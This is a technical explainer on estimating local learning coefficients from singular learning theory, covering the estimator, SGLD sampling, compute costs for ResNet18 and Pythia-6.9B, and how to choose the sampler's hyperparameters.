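# The compute cost of estimating local learning coefficients across training checkpoints

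## What is the local learning coefficient, and why measure it at many checkpoints?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights of a trained neural network can change without hurting its performance. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Researchers interpret the LLC as a measure of complexity, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, does.

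A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A small experimental model may have a few thousand, and a large language model has billions. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data, and training lowers it in many small steps. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, and training as a walk downhill. During training, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

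The theory is about the population loss, which is the average loss over everything the data source could produce. But experimenters only have the empirical loss, which is the average over the examples collected.

### Volume scaling in two small examples

Take a point w₀ at the bottom of a valley in the population loss, and a ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. Fix a small tolerance ε and collect every point in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than ε. The volume of that set, V(ε), shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to give the law it follows for small ε:

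V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, a positive rational number. The whole number m is the local multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ. In terms of information, specifying the low-loss set takes about λ more bits when an already small tolerance is halved.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two losses, each with two weights. The first is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl. The points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to the first power of ε, so λ = 1.

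The second is w₁²·w₂⁴. This loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross with arms that taper outwards. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, integration gives an area of 4(2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2)). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the bowl's low-loss disc covers less than 0.01% of the square and the cross covers 19%. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller removes fifteen sixteenths of the disc's area but only about half of the cross's. A lower LLC therefore means that more settings close to the minimum are nearly as good. This is usually called degeneracy, and the second loss is more degenerate than the first.

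The logarithm doesn't appear in either example, but it does for the loss w₁²·w₂², where both weights constrain the region equally tightly. The area then behaves like ε^(1/2)·(−log ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, and it is positive definite when a change in any direction has some first-order effect. A model that fails either condition is singular. According to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012), models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular, including neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models.

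Many networks fail the first condition because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Halving all the weights and biases going into a layer of these units and doubling the weights coming out leaves the network's function exactly the same. The same is true of multiplying the incoming weights and biases by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by it, so a whole curve of parameters gives the same model.

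Near its minimum, the loss of a regular model with d parameters looks like a quadratic bowl in d dimensions. Each axis of the low-loss region has a length proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. For a singular model, λ is at most d/2, because a smooth loss has zero gradient at its minimum and so rises from there no faster than some quadratic bowl. The low-loss region therefore contains the low-loss region of that bowl, and any direction in which the loss stays flat or rises only as a fourth power adds further volume.

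Half the parameter count is thus an upper bound on the LLC, but often a poor estimate of it. Both toy losses have two parameters, so the bound is 1 for each. Deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity, show the same problem at a larger scale. A theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact learning coefficients. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) evaluated her formula for random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that the coefficient fell as the networks got deeper, even though the number of parameters rose.

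An older way to measure the breadth of a valley uses the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The determinant is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures in different directions. If any curvature is zero, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Lau and colleagues point out that this is the case in neural networks. The Hessian also doesn't distinguish one kind of flatness from another. For example, all second derivatives of both w₁²·w₂⁴ and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ are zero at the origin, but the LLC is 1/4 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second.

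Counting the non-zero curvatures constrains λ, but much too loosely to follow a network through training. The LessWrong forum post *the hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* proves that if r of the d curvatures are non-zero, λ lies between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4. For a network with a million parameters and 100,000 non-zero curvatures, λ is between 50,000 and 275,000.

The LLC has another advantage over measures of curvature. Rescaling a ReLU network as described above changes its curvatures but not its behaviour. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Their proof shows that such a change stretches volumes near the minimum by a factor between two fixed positive numbers, which can alter the constant c but not the exponent.

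The LLC measures how complex a solution is for a particular model to implement, which can differ from ordinary ideas of simplicity. Lau and colleagues built an example of this, partly in reply to a critic of the theory. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and the lookup table has 1/16, so the lookup table is the simpler solution by this measure, purely because of how w enters the formula. Lau and colleagues conjecture that real networks may be less arbitrary than this.

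### The free energy formula

The exponent earns its place in statistics through a theorem about Bayesian learning. Average the probability that a model gives to n observed examples over all settings of its parameters, weighted by a prior. The negative logarithm of that average is the free energy, and a lower value means that the model accounts for the data better. For regular models the free energy is approximately n times the lowest loss plus (d/2)·log n, the expression behind the widely used Bayesian information criterion. Watanabe proved that for singular models the second term changes:

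F ≈ n·L(w₀) + λ·log n

Here L is the empirical loss, and the next correction, −(m − 1)·log log n, is smaller. The learning coefficient λ takes the place of half the parameter count. To leading order, a Bayesian learner's excess error also falls as λ/n with more data.

Restricting the average to a neighbourhood of one minimum gives a local free energy, with the LLC as the coefficient of log n. The Bayesian posterior concentrates in the valley whose local free energy is lowest, and which valley that is can change with n. Suppose one valley has an LLC of 10, and a second has an LLC of 50 but a loss lower by 0.01. With few examples the first valley has the lower free energy, because the second valley's complexity penalty outweighs its small gain in fit. But the gain grows in proportion to n and the penalty only as log n, so the second valley has the lower free energy above about 43,000 examples,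 ignoring the smaller terms. The theory thus predicts that learning can proceed in jumps, with the loss falling and the LLC rising at each one.

These results assume that the examples are independent draws from one source and that the model satisfies a technical condition on the variance of its log-likelihood. The condition holds if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume this condition for experiments on real data.

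### From a theorem to a measurement

For a long time the formula was hard to use, because λ depends on the true distribution of the data, which is unknown in practice. Watanabe solved this problem in the same 2012 paper, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2013. His method reduces the influence of the data on the posterior by a factor of log n and draws parameters at random from the resulting looser distribution. He proved that n times the average loss of those draws exceeds n times the loss at the best parameter by λ·log n, to leading order. Drawing parameters and averaging their loss doesn't require knowing the true distribution, so λ could now be estimated.

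Watanabe's method was hard to apply to neural networks for two reasons. It explores the whole parameter space, which is infeasible in millions of dimensions, and standard samplers compute a gradient over the entire dataset at every step. In 2023 Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei addressed both problems in a paper first titled *Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient*. They added a pull towards the trained weights, which keeps the sampler near them so that the result describes that neighbourhood. They also used a noisy form of gradient descent that computes each step from a minibatch, a small random portion of the data. Zach Furman and George Wang joined as authors for the version published at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics (Lau, Furman et al., 2025).

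Furman and Lau note that using minibatches removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, so experiments are needed to check whether the estimate is close to the true LLC.

### Why a curve over training

A single LLC estimate for a modern network is hard to interpret, because there is usually no known true value to compare it with and no natural scale for judging whether, say, 150 is high. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between models that share a context and differ in one respect. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum. Most runs ended with a training loss of zero, so the loss could not be used to distinguish them. But the LLC estimates were lower for the runs with a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum, which also had higher test accuracy.

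Checkpoints from a single training run can be compared closely because they share the same architecture and data. The free energy argument also suggests that if learning moves between regions of different degeneracy, a change in λ may mark a change in what the network has learned, even while the loss is falling smoothly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, using plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into stages. They argue that the method can reveal developments "invisible in the loss" without researchers having to know beforehand what to look for. Designing a test for a particular circuit, by contrast, requires already suspecting that the circuit is forming.

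The theory supports this use less firmly than it supports the definition. The free energy formula describes how a Bayesian posterior changes as the number of examples grows, whereas ordinary training follows one set of weights through time. Hoogland and colleagues treat the change in the posterior as an analogy for training, and say that the general connection between the two is not yet understood. The definition also requires a local minimum, which a network halfway through training has generally not reached. The estimation formula still produces a number, and Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training provided the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough.

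Using the curve this way also requires many checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues find plateaus by lightly smoothing the curve and looking for places where its slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. With only a handful of checkpoints, the slope would be hard to estimate, and a short-lived change could fall between two of them. Researchers can't pick the few informative checkpoints in advance because they don't yet know when the changes occur.

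### Why each point needs its own sampling run

Measuring λ at many checkpoints would take little compute if we could calculate it from the network's formula. In principle, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 makes this possible. It guarantees that, near any minimum, some change of coordinates turns the loss into a product of powers of the new coordinates. If a coordinate u appears in the loss as u^(2k), and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by u^h, then u gives the ratio (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these ratios.

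The toy loss w₁²·w₂⁴ is already a product of powers. Its contributions are 1/2 and 1/4, and the smaller, 1/4, is the λ found above. For the bowl, substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies areas by a factor of u₁, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

The theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but they can be hard to find. Watanabe works through a neural network with only three parameters, for which the loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Even this example requires four overlapping coordinate systems to show that λ = 3/4, half of what the parameter count would suggest.

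Mathematicians have worked out exact values for a limited set of models, mostly one family at a time. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, list mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, deep linear networks and factor analysis. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) adds three-layer networks with ReLU units. For three-layer networks with general smooth (real-analytic) activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound on the LLC. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues contribute the first algorithm that computes the exact value for any polynomial loss with two parameters. They write that sampling is the only generally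 applicable method beyond such special cases.

Measuring the volume directly is also impractical. If λ is 100, which is tiny for a neural network, each halving of the tolerance shrinks the low-loss region by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, so points scattered at random in the ball would almost never land in it. The LessWrong guide *learning coefficient estimation the details* explains how practitioners can instead construct a probability distribution in which λ controls an average, draw samples from it, and solve for λ. That distribution is centred on one checkpoint's weights, so sampling has to start again from the new weights at the next checkpoint.

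## What does one estimate compute, and what does it cost?

An LLC estimate measures how much a network's loss rises, on average, when a sampler moves the weights at random near a checkpoint. The sampler takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, and each takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step on the same batch. Estimating the LLC at one checkpoint therefore takes about as much compute as continuing training for a short while.

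### The estimator

Write w₀ for the checkpoint's weights, L for the empirical loss and n for the number of examples. Lau and colleagues give each setting of the weights w a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²)

The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss, and the second favours weights close to the checkpoint. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localization strength γ sets how tightly it holds to the checkpoint. The LLC estimate is then

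λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint)

The volume law explains why this works. Near a minimum with multiplicity 1, the volume of weights with excess loss below x is proportional to x^λ, so the volume with excess loss close to x is proportional to x^(λ−1), the derivative up to a constant. Ignoring the pull, the distribution multiplies this by exp(−nβ·x). The average of x is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives λ.

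With β = 1/log n, the formula is Watanabe's theorem about the average loss of random draws, rearranged to solve for λ. Furman and Lau print the factor in front as 1/β, but it should be β. With a million examples, their version gives a result about 190 times too large. For large models, researchers often choose the product nβ directly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used nβ = 30 for Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints.

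For the two toy losses from the definition of the LLC, integration gives the exact average that the formula needs. Without a pull, the formula then returns exactly 1, the true LLC, for the bowl w₁² + w₂² at any nβ. For w₁²·w₂⁴ on the square between −1 and 1, it returns 0.18 at nβ = 30 and 0.24 at nβ = 10,000, while the true value is 0.25. The error is larger at low nβ because the volume law holds only for small tolerances, and many draws have a loss too high for it to be accurate.

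The pull also lowers the result. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the formula for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A direction adds the full one half to the estimate only if its curvature is much larger than γ/(nβ). Both directions of the bowl have curvature 2, so with nβ = 30 and a weak pull of γ = 1, the estimate is 0.98. With γ = 300, which Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, it is only 0.17, because the pull keeps the sampler from moving far enough for the curvature to have much effect.

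Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled weights. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, so a rise of 3.3 divides the geometric mean of that probability by about 28. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia models, so the sampled networks predicted text far worse than the checkpoint did. This is consistent with Ji and colleagues' report that, under standard settings, the sampler moves each weight of a billion-parameter Pythia model by several times its typical size.

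### How the sampler moves

Nobody can average over every setting of a network's weights, so the average has to come from samples. The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Writing η for the step size and L_B for the loss on the current minibatch, one step is

w_new = w − (η/2)·[nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w − w₀)] + √η·ξ

Here ξ is a fresh random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them in random directions. With the right balance between the three, the weights keep moving without settling at a minimum. If the steps are small and the chain is long enough, the weight values it visits approximate draws from the target distribution.

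The ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues give an idea of the sizes involved. They used η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1 on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images, so nβ is about 4,600 at the theoretical temperature. The rest is arithmetic from these settings:

- The gradient term is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of about 0.0005.
- The noise moves each weight by about 0.00045 per step. Random moves partly cancel, so over a chain of 3,000 steps they add up to about 0.024.
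- The pull undoes one ten-millionth of a weight's displacement per step, or 0.03% over the whole chain.

In this experiment, the pull has almost no effect in directions where the loss is flat. The chain stays near the checkpoint in those directions because it is short.

A single step size suits some weights better than others, because gradients can differ greatly in scale from layer to layer. Preconditioned SGLD gives each weight its own step size, usually based on a running average of its squared gradients, as in the RMSProp optimizer. Weights with large gradients take smaller steps. The method scales the noise to match, so it still targets the same distribution. Urdshals and colleagues used this version for Pythia. It stores one more number per weight and adds very little arithmetic.

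### The procedure

A complete estimate for one checkpoint goes as follows.

1. Choose the step size, nβ, γ, the batch size, and the number of chains and steps, usually after a search over trial settings.
2. Load the checkpoint's weights w₀ and compute the loss there. This is the baseline.
3. Start a chain at w₀.
4. Take a minibatch, run the network forwards on it and record the loss.
5. Run the network backwards to get the gradient of that loss.
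6. Update every weight with the SGLD formula.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the chain reaches its chosen length.
8. Discard the losses from the burn-in, average the rest, subtract the baseline and multiply by nβ.
9. Repeat from step 3 with different random numbers for each further chain, and average the results.

In step 4, the estimator needs the loss over the whole dataset at each sampled setting of the weights, which would take a lot of compute. Lau and colleagues instead use the minibatch loss as an unbiased estimate of the full loss. The forward pass needed for the gradient already produces this number, so recording it requires no extra passes through the model. They also shuffle the dataset once and work through it in consecutive segments, which avoids drawing a new random minibatch at every step.

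The baseline needs some care because the estimate multiplies any error in it by nβ. A baseline that is too low by 0.01 raises the estimate by 0.3 at nβ = 30 and by 46 at nβ = 4,600. The pseudocode of Lau and colleagues computes the baseline on the entire dataset. Urdshals and colleagues used eight minibatches for Pythia, where the dataset is enormous and nβ is small.

### Counting the operations

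For a language model, two short formulas give the cost of the sampling:

tokens = chains × steps × batch size × context length

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and the context length is the number of tokens in each training sequence. The second formula is a standard rule of thumb for training. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the network's intermediate values. The rule ignores the operations that compare tokens with one another in the attention layers. These usually add a few percent for a large model with a context of about 2,000 tokens.

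The baseline needs only forward passes, so its compute is 2 × parameters × tokens. The same formula applies to measuring the loss on any additional dataset during sampling. DevInterp, a Python library from the research organisation Timaeus, lets users add such datasets and choose how many batches of each to evaluate per draw.

The number of steps in the formula includes every step the sampler takes, even those whose loss is left out of the average. DevInterp calculates a chain's length as the number of draws times the steps between draws, plus the burn-in. For example, 200 draws spaced five steps apart after a burn-in of 500 steps need 1,500 steps. Burn-in can make up most of a chain. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their experiments on ResNet18 and deep linear networks, so only 300 of the 3,000 steps in a ResNet18 chain contributed to the estimate.

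Updating the weights, including adding the noise and the pull toward the checkpoint's weights, takes perhaps a few dozen operations per weight at each step. The forward and backward passes take about 390,000 operations per weight on a batch of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

For a small network, a single LLC estimate can take a lot of compute relative to training. In their learning-rate experiments, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 images and ran each LLC estimate for 3,000 steps on batches of 2,048. Training therefore processed 15.4 million images, and each estimate processed 6.1 million, or 40% as many.

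### Why the sampler uses minibatches

If each step uses a full-dataset gradient, its compute grows in proportion to the dataset. In the ResNet18 experiments, a full gradient would have taken 24 times as much compute as a minibatch gradient. For Lau and colleagues' larger deep linear networks, with a million examples and batches of 500, the ratio is 2,000. For Pythia, it is in the millions. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, and one full gradient over those tokens would take as much compute as the entire training run.

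A minibatch gradient adds noise that is not part of the distribution the sampler is meant to draw from. The gradient is multiplied by the step size η, so the variance of this noise is proportional to η², while the variance of the deliberate noise is proportional to η. Halving the step size therefore halves the variance of the minibatch noise relative to that of the deliberate noise. In the ResNet18 settings, the minibatch adds only about 0.05% to the variance for a weight whose gradient has a variance of 1 across images.

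But smaller steps mean more of them, so the saving per step could in principle disappear. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, worked out when this happens. They fix a target accuracy δ, so that the mean squared error of an average should be at most δ². They then calculate how the total cost depends on the dataset size n and the batch size b. When n is at least 1/δ² and b is much smaller than n, the costs are, up to constant factors and a shared logarithm,

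full gradients: n/δ

minibatches: the larger of b/δ and 1/δ²

The compute needed for one estimate grows in proportion to the size of the dataset with full gradients, but is independent of it with minibatches. For δ = 0.01, a million examples and a batch size of 32, a full-gradient step takes about 31,000 times as much compute as a minibatch step. Minibatch gradients are noisier and require about three times as many steps, so they reduce the total compute by a factor of about 10,000.

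Full gradients take less compute only when the dataset has fewer than 1/δ examples and the minibatch is a small enough fraction of it. With δ = 0.01 and 50 examples, full gradients take less compute if the batch has fewer than 25. Anyone studying a language model is far from this situation. Majka and colleagues also correct an earlier analysis, which had concluded that batch size does not affect the total compute SGLD requires.

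These formulas are a guide to how compute scales, but they can't predict how much compute an LLC estimate needs. The proofs assume that the loss on each example is shaped like a single bowl, with curvature bounded above and below, which rules out the flat valleys that make the LLC interesting. They also assume that the quantity being averaged has a bounded slope, but an LLC estimate averages the loss itself, and the slope of a quadratic loss grows without limit. Majka and colleagues warn that the comparison may change for such quantities. Still, the basic reason for using minibatches doesn't depend on the theorem, and Furman and Lau saw the same widening gap in running time when they increased the dataset for a small ReLU network.

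### A worked example: Pythia-6.9B

Urdshals and colleagues report the settings and running time for Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A single estimate took about 3.5 hours on one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The table separates the figures they report from those derived by arithmetic.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 4 | reported |
| Steps per chain | 100 | reported |
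| Batch | 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens | reported |
| Baseline | 8 batches | reported |
| Time on one H200 | about 3.5 hours | reported |
| Tokens per step | 65,536 | calculated |
| Tokens sampled in total | 26.2 million | calculated |
| Operations for sampling | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | calculated |
| Operations for the baseline | 7 × 10¹⁵ | calculated |
| Average speed | 86 trillion operations per second | calculated |

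The baseline accounts for less than 1% of the total GPU time, so the total depends almost entirely on the sampling steps. Each of the 400 steps took 31.5 seconds of GPU time on average.

The LLC estimate ran at about 9% of the H200's peak speed for multiplying ordinary matrices in 16-bit arithmetic. That peak is about 990 trillion operations per second on the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. NVIDIA lists a peak twice as high, 1,979 trillion, but that figure applies to matrices in which half the entries are zeros in a fixed pattern. At 40% of the ordinary peak, which is roughly what well-tuned training runs of large models achieve, the same estimate would take about 46 minutes.

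The number format affects how slow the run looks, but Urdshals and colleagues don't report which one they used. The tensor cores can also process 32-bit numbers at reduced precision, in a format called TF32. Its peak for ordinary matrices is about 495 trillion operations per second, and the run reached 17% of that. Full 32-bit arithmetic is unlikely, since NVIDIA lists a peak of only 67 trillion operations per second for it, which is below the speed the run achieved. Even at the full 32-bit peak, the sampling would have taken 4.5 hours.

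The software may explain part of the gap. Urdshals and colleagues used an implementation based on TransformerLens, a library that gives researchers access to a model's internal values and isn't built mainly for speed. Moving the weights in and out of memory for the SGLD update is unlikely to be the cause. The H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once as 32-bit numbers takes about 6 milliseconds, and ten such passes would take up a fifth of a percent of each step. The 3.5 hours therefore seem specific to this implementation, and a faster one could probably take considerably less time without changing the estimate.

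Comparing an estimate with training gives a measure of compute that doesn't depend on hardware speed. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. One LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B therefore processes as many tokens as 12.5 training steps, and it needs about as many operations because both use a forward and a backward pass for each token. The full training run had 143,000 steps, so a single estimate takes less than 0.01% of the training compute, compared with 40% for ResNet18.

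The difference comes mostly from how much data each estimate processed. The ResNet18 estimate processed 6.1 million images, while the Pythia estimate processed only 12,800 sequences, about 480 times fewer. The training runs differ much less, since Pythia trained on about 146 million sequences, 9.5 times the 15.4 million images used for ResNet18. The Pythia estimate used batches of 32 sequences and chains of 100 steps, while the ResNet18 estimate used batches of 2,048 images and chains of 3,000 steps. The Pythia estimate's low compute relative to training therefore depends partly on the assumption that 100 steps are enough.

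### What extra chains buy

A single chain gives an estimate without a reliable error bar, because its successive draws are correlated and the spread of their losses can't be treated like the spread of independent measurements. Separate chains use different random numbers and don't influence one another, so the spread between their estimates shows how much of the result is due to chance in the sampling. DevInterp returns the estimate from each chain and the mean of these estimates.

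Suppose four chains return 96, 99, 101 and 104. Their mean is 100 and their standard deviation is 3.4. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of chains gives a standard error of 1.7. With only four chains, the standard deviation is itself uncertain. After the usual correction for this, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95 to 105. Halving the standard error would take 16 chains, and so four times the compute.

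The error bar doesn't include errors that all the chains share. The chains start from the same weights and use the same step size, pull, temperature and baseline. If every chain stops before its loss has levelled off, their estimates will all be too low, yet may agree closely. Close agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, which is useful when comparing checkpoints, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is near the true LLC.

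More chains also mean more burn-in, because each chain needs its own. With a budget of 400 steps and a burn-in of 50, one long chain leaves 350 steps to average, while four chains of 100 steps leave 200. A single long chain would make better use of the compute if error bars weren't needed and time didn't matter.

The other reason to use several chains is that they can shorten the wait, which usually matters. Each step of a chain starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order. But different chains can run at the same time, on separate GPUs or on one GPU with enough memory for several copies of the weights. Spreading the Pythia-6.9B estimate over four H200s, with one chain on each, would cut the wait from 3.5 hours to about 53 minutes if each GPU ran at the same speed, though the total would still be 3.5 GPU-hours.

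## How are the sampler's settings chosen, and what does the search cost?

Researchers choose the sampler's settings by running trial estimates with different combinations and keeping one for which every chain settles and stays stable. For a large model, a thorough search can take as much compute as estimating the LLC at dozens of checkpoints.

### Step size, number of steps and burn-in

Furman and Lau found that the step size η matters most for accuracy. If it is too small, the chain doesn't get far enough from the checkpoint in the steps available, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the sampler overshoots and the estimate is too high. In the worst case the loss grows until the computer returns NaN ("not a number").

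We can calculate both errors for a single direction in which the loss is a bowl with curvature μ. Write a = nβμ + γ for the combined strength with which the loss and the pull draw the weight back. With exact gradients, each SGLD step multiplies the weight's displacement by 1 − ηa/2 and adds noise with variance η. Once the two effects balance, this direction contributes

½ · (nβμ/a) · 1/(1 − ηa/4)

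to the estimate. The last factor is the error from taking steps of finite size. It adds 2.6% when ηa is 0.1 and 33% when ηa is 1, and it doubles the contribution when ηa is 2. When ηa is above 4, the displacement grows at every step and the chain diverges.

The chain starts at the checkpoint, so it also takes time to reach this balance. After t steps, the contribution is about 1 − exp(−ηa·t) of its final value. After 200 steps, that is 86% if ηa is 0.01 but only 18% if ηa is 0.001. At the smaller value, reaching 95% takes 3,000 steps.

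The choice is hard because a network has both steep and shallow directions. The steepest direction limits the step size, and the shallowest determines how many steps the chain needs. If a is 10,000 times larger in one direction than in another, a step size that gives ηa = 0.1 in the first gives 0.00001 in the second, where the chain would need about 300,000 steps to reach 95%. Preconditioned SGLD can narrow this gap, and the RMSProp version performed best in *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers.

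Furman and Lau say that running more steps than necessary wastes compute but never makes the estimate less accurate, which is safe to assume for a chain that starts at a minimum. At a mid-training checkpoint, a longer chain has more time to reach weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which reduces the estimate.

If the burn-in is too short, the average includes the low losses from the start of the chain. Suppose the loss rises steadily for 50 steps and then stays level for another 150. Averaging all 200 steps underestimates the total rise by 12.5%, and discarding the first 50 removes this error. Making the burn-in longer than necessary leaves fewer losses to average, which makes the result noisier for the same compute.

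### Localization strength

A γ that is too high lowers the estimate, as in the bowl example. If γ is too low, the chain can escape to a region with lower loss. The average sampled loss may then fall below the baseline, giving a negative estimate. The true LLC is always positive, so a negative estimate is easy to recognise as a failure. A partial escape is harder to notice because it may lower the estimate only somewhat, leaving it positive.

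The journal version of the transformer study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), includes a guide to choosing these settings. It recommends the smallest γ that prevents escapes, so that the sampler can explore as freely as possible.

But a weaker pull makes the sampler settle more slowly in flat directions. In a completely flat direction, only the pull limits how far the weight drifts, so settling takes about 1/(ηγ) steps. Hoogland and colleagues used η = 0.0003 and γ = 13.3 for a small transformer trained on linear regression problems, which gives about 250 steps. They ran chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000, which leaves a reasonable margin. With γ ten times smaller, flat directions would take about 2,500 steps to settle, and the 1,000-step burn-in would be too short.

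Values of γ don't transfer directly between papers. In Hoogland and colleagues' paper, the γ term in the sampling formula is half what the probability distribution implies. Furman and Lau's formulas also differ by a factor of two, because they include the ½ in front of γ in the update but omit it from the distribution. Anyone copying a value should check which convention the code follows.

### Effective inverse temperature

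When nβ is too low, the sampler mostly samples points whose loss may be too high for the volume law to hold. When nβ is too high, the gradient term becomes large, so the step size has to shrink to keep the chain stable, and the chain needs more steps.

Watanabe's theory gives β = 1/log n, so nβ = n/log n. For a dataset of a million sequences this is about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues found that such high values forced them to use very small steps, along with larger batches to control the gradient noise. They replaced the dataset size n with the batch size m, which gives

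nβ = m/log m

For the batches of 100 sequences they used with small language models, nβ is 21.7, over 3,000 times smaller than 72,000. Urdshals and colleagues also couldn't get stable estimates for Pythia at the theoretical temperature and used nβ = 30 instead.

A high nβ also amplifies noise in the measured losses, because the estimate multiplies their average by nβ. Suppose the loss varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the batch size is 32. The average over 400 steps then has a standard error of about 0.0044 from the choice of sequences alone. The resulting standard error in the estimate is 0.13 at nβ = 30 but 320 at nβ = 72,000, which would be too large to measure an LLC in the hundreds reliably.

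Lowering nβ makes the estimate practical to compute but may change what it measures, so estimates at different temperatures aren't directly comparable. Urdshals and colleagues therefore kept the same settings for all checkpoints of a given model. They assume the effect of the temperature doesn't distort comparisons between checkpoints.

### Batch size and number of chains

Compute grows in proportion to the batch size, so the best choice is the smallest batch that gives a stable estimate. Small batches make the recorded loss noisier, and their gradient noise can push the sampler too far from the checkpoint.

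Hoogland and colleagues tested batch sizes of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 on eight checkpoints of their regression transformer. The batch size made a negligible difference to the estimates, even though the largest batch takes eight times as much compute as the smallest. They didn't report results for batches below 1,024, so the test doesn't show how small a batch can be before the estimates change.

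They also tried measuring the loss on a fresh minibatch at each step instead of reusing the one that supplied the gradient. This also made little difference, and the extra forward pass would have added about a third to the compute. In another test, they drew batches from pools of 1,024 to 524,288 examples, and the estimates levelled off well before the largest size.

Under the rule nβ = m/log m, changing the batch size m also changes the temperature. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 raises nβ from 9.2 to 148. At a fixed nβ, this increase would cut the variance of the gradient noise by a factor of 32. Under the rule, the variance instead rises by a factor of 8 at the same step size, because it also depends on the square of nβ. Someone testing whether batch size matters should therefore hold nβ fixed.

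With too few chains, one bad chain can distort the average unnoticed. Adding chains takes more compute and doesn't correct a bad step size or temperature. Hoogland and colleagues used 10 chains for the regression transformer and 20 for the language models. The regression transformer's chains differed a lot, but repeating the whole estimate with new random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 4.2, averaged over training.

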